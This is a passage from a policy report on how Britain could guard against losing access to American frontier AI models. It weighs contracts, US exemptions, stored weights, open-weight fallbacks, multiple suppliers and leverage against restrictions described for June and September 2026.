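| Assets the US would miss | No help | Possibly some | Years of investment |

### Guarantees from companies and from Washington

In October 2025 a British minister, Lord Vallance, said the government was making agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere "to ensure resilient access" to their models, according to Parallel Parliament. Eight months later Anthropic switched off its two newest models within hours of receiving the US order. Even a binding contract would not have prevented this, because the company risked prosecution if it kept supplying foreigners. At most, a contract could have promised refunds or continued access to an older model.

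A contract would have been more useful in September, when the White House made a request with no legal force. Anthropic could have replied that it was contractually bound to give AISI early access, though it might still have complied with the request for fear of new export controls.

Only the US government can promise to exempt Britain from US orders. In June, an exemption could have covered a short list of British bodies, including the operators of power and water networks, much as Lutnick's later exemption did for American organisations. An agreement on testing would have helped even more in the September dispute, because it could have required the White House to consult the British government first. But Britain could not have enforced either promise. Even the UKUSA Agreement lets the United States withdraw after giving notice, and it provides no tribunal.

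Guarantees of access would cost little money, but Washington would probably want something in return. Onwurah told the Commons that Britain's pharmaceutical agreement with the United States included tariff exemptions but also appeared to involve commitments on core parts of domestic policy. She thought health spending and medicine prices should depend primarily on the needs of British patients. In an agreement on AI access, Washington could similarly seek commitments on online safety or the testing of models.

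### Weights held in Britain

A British copy of a model's weights would protect Britain only if it ran on computers that Britain controlled. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* says that Britain hosts about 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent of the world total. It warns that the rest of the capacity in Britain "could become unusable" if foreign owners or their governments restricted access.

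In June, a copy of Fable 5 held in Britain would have helped only if Anthropic had delivered it before the order arrived, three days after the model's release. Britain would more likely have held an older model, and Anthropic kept those running anyway. In September, AISI needed to examine a model it had never seen, so a copy of an earlier one would not have helped.

Stored weights would be much more valuable if Washington barred every American model, old and new, for months. They are also the hardest form of access to obtain. Companies guard them closely because a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Washington would also have a stronger legal case for controlling the transfer, because handing over weights is much more clearly an export than letting foreigners query a model. Running a model for a few government agencies would take much less computing power than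 a £750 million supercomputer provides, but the agencies would have to pay for secure machines and staff to run them.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep using it without its developer's permission. The best ones are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. Whether the lag matters depends on the task. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same software flaws that had alarmed American officials when Fable 5 found them. But a team defending a power network against attackers with newer models could not assume that Kimi would also find harder flaws.

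In Singapore's parliament on 7 July, the MP Kenneth Tiong asked how far behind the frontier the government would accept being if it lost access. The ministry for digital development replied that frontier models were helpful for specific uses, such as advanced research (MDDI, 2026). Britain could usefully set an acceptable lag for each important public service, because a delay that hardly affects a tax office might be dangerous for a team repairing hospital networks.

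In June, few British users needed an open-weight fallback because they could return to Claude Opus 4.8 or use OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September, a fallback would not have helped AISI, whose job was to find out what Mythos 5.1 itself could do.

Unlike a stored copy of an American model, an open-weight model lets users switch to a better version whenever a developer publishes one. The invented agency's older American model does 80 percent of its work for the first 30 days of a cutoff and 40 percent after that, so the agency loses the equivalent of 426 days' full use over a two-year cutoff. If it could switch after 30 days to a succession of open-weight models that always did 70 percent of the work, it would lose (30 × 0.2) + (700 × 0.3) = 216 days, about half as much. The benefit would disappear if developers stopped publishing strong models.

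The agency would need computers and trained staff to run the model. It would also have to check a Chinese model for hidden weaknesses, and some defence users would probably reject one however well it performed. Supporting British alternatives costs more. *Capability, control and growth*, a report by the consultancy Public First, estimates that one measure to encourage the development and release of open-source AI in Britain would cost £69 million a year. It forecasts a return of more than 20 to 1, mostly through private research and benefits to other companies. That seems optimistic, and even if it is right, an economic return does not show that the models would be good enough in a cutoff.

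### Several suppliers

Using more than one supplier is the cheapest of these protections and would have worked best in June. A bank that lost Fable 5 could have moved its work to GPT-5.5 that weekend if it already had a contract and had tested its software with both models. The main costs are preparing this backup and keeping it up to date.

But Washington can restrict all American suppliers at the same time. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers in late June, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still unavailable. Commerce cleared GPT-5.6 for public release on 9 July, twelve days after the restriction began, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026). So for a few days most British users could get neither company's newest model. In September the White House made its request to both companies. In any case, AISI could not have studied Anthropic's model by testing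 OpenAI's.

Narayan's account of diversification has the same weakness. He described a "ladder of strategic leverage" on which Britain first secures enough of what it needs, then buys from more suppliers, and finally builds in selected areas. To reduce dependence on Nvidia's chips, he had approached British firms and three American ones, Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova. The American companies could protect Britain from a shortage at Nvidia, but a US export order could stop all three from supplying it. A supplier outside the United States would offer better protection, though Britain would have to accept weaker models or pay to improve them.

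### Assets the United States would miss

The last step on Narayan's ladder is to make things that other countries need. Britain's hardware plan cites Arm, whose technology is in many of the most advanced AI chips, and CHERI, a British design that can eliminate whole classes of security flaws in processors. Both are strengths, but threatening to withhold Arm's technology would damage Britain's most valuable company, so Washington would have reason to doubt the threat.

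Britain had Arm, military bases and GCHQ's intelligence in June, and still got no exemption. According to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, the MPs cited the American restrictions as evidence against the government's idea of sovereignty as leverage. But letting the British public use Fable 5 would have defeated the purpose of the order, so leverage might still work in a dispute where Washington could give way with little harm to its own aims.

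The events of September were closer to that kind of dispute, and the asset at stake was AISI itself. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes AISI's early access as "a system of patronage" that depended on American companies and, officials suspected, on the US government. The Cabinet Office announced on 12 October that the institute was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government. The announcement supports the Telegraph's report of the day before, but it does not explain what persuaded Washington. AISI's skill probably helped, because the companies had their own reason to want its tests back. Keeping those tests better than anyone else's would also cost much less than building a national chip industry.

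Nobody has yet tested IPPR's idea of collective leverage. The G7 leaders who discussed access for "trusted partners" in June are not known to have offered Washington anything in exchange or threatened to withhold anything. Commerce lifted the controls for every country two weeks later, so the leaders did not have to maintain a joint approach through a long refusal.
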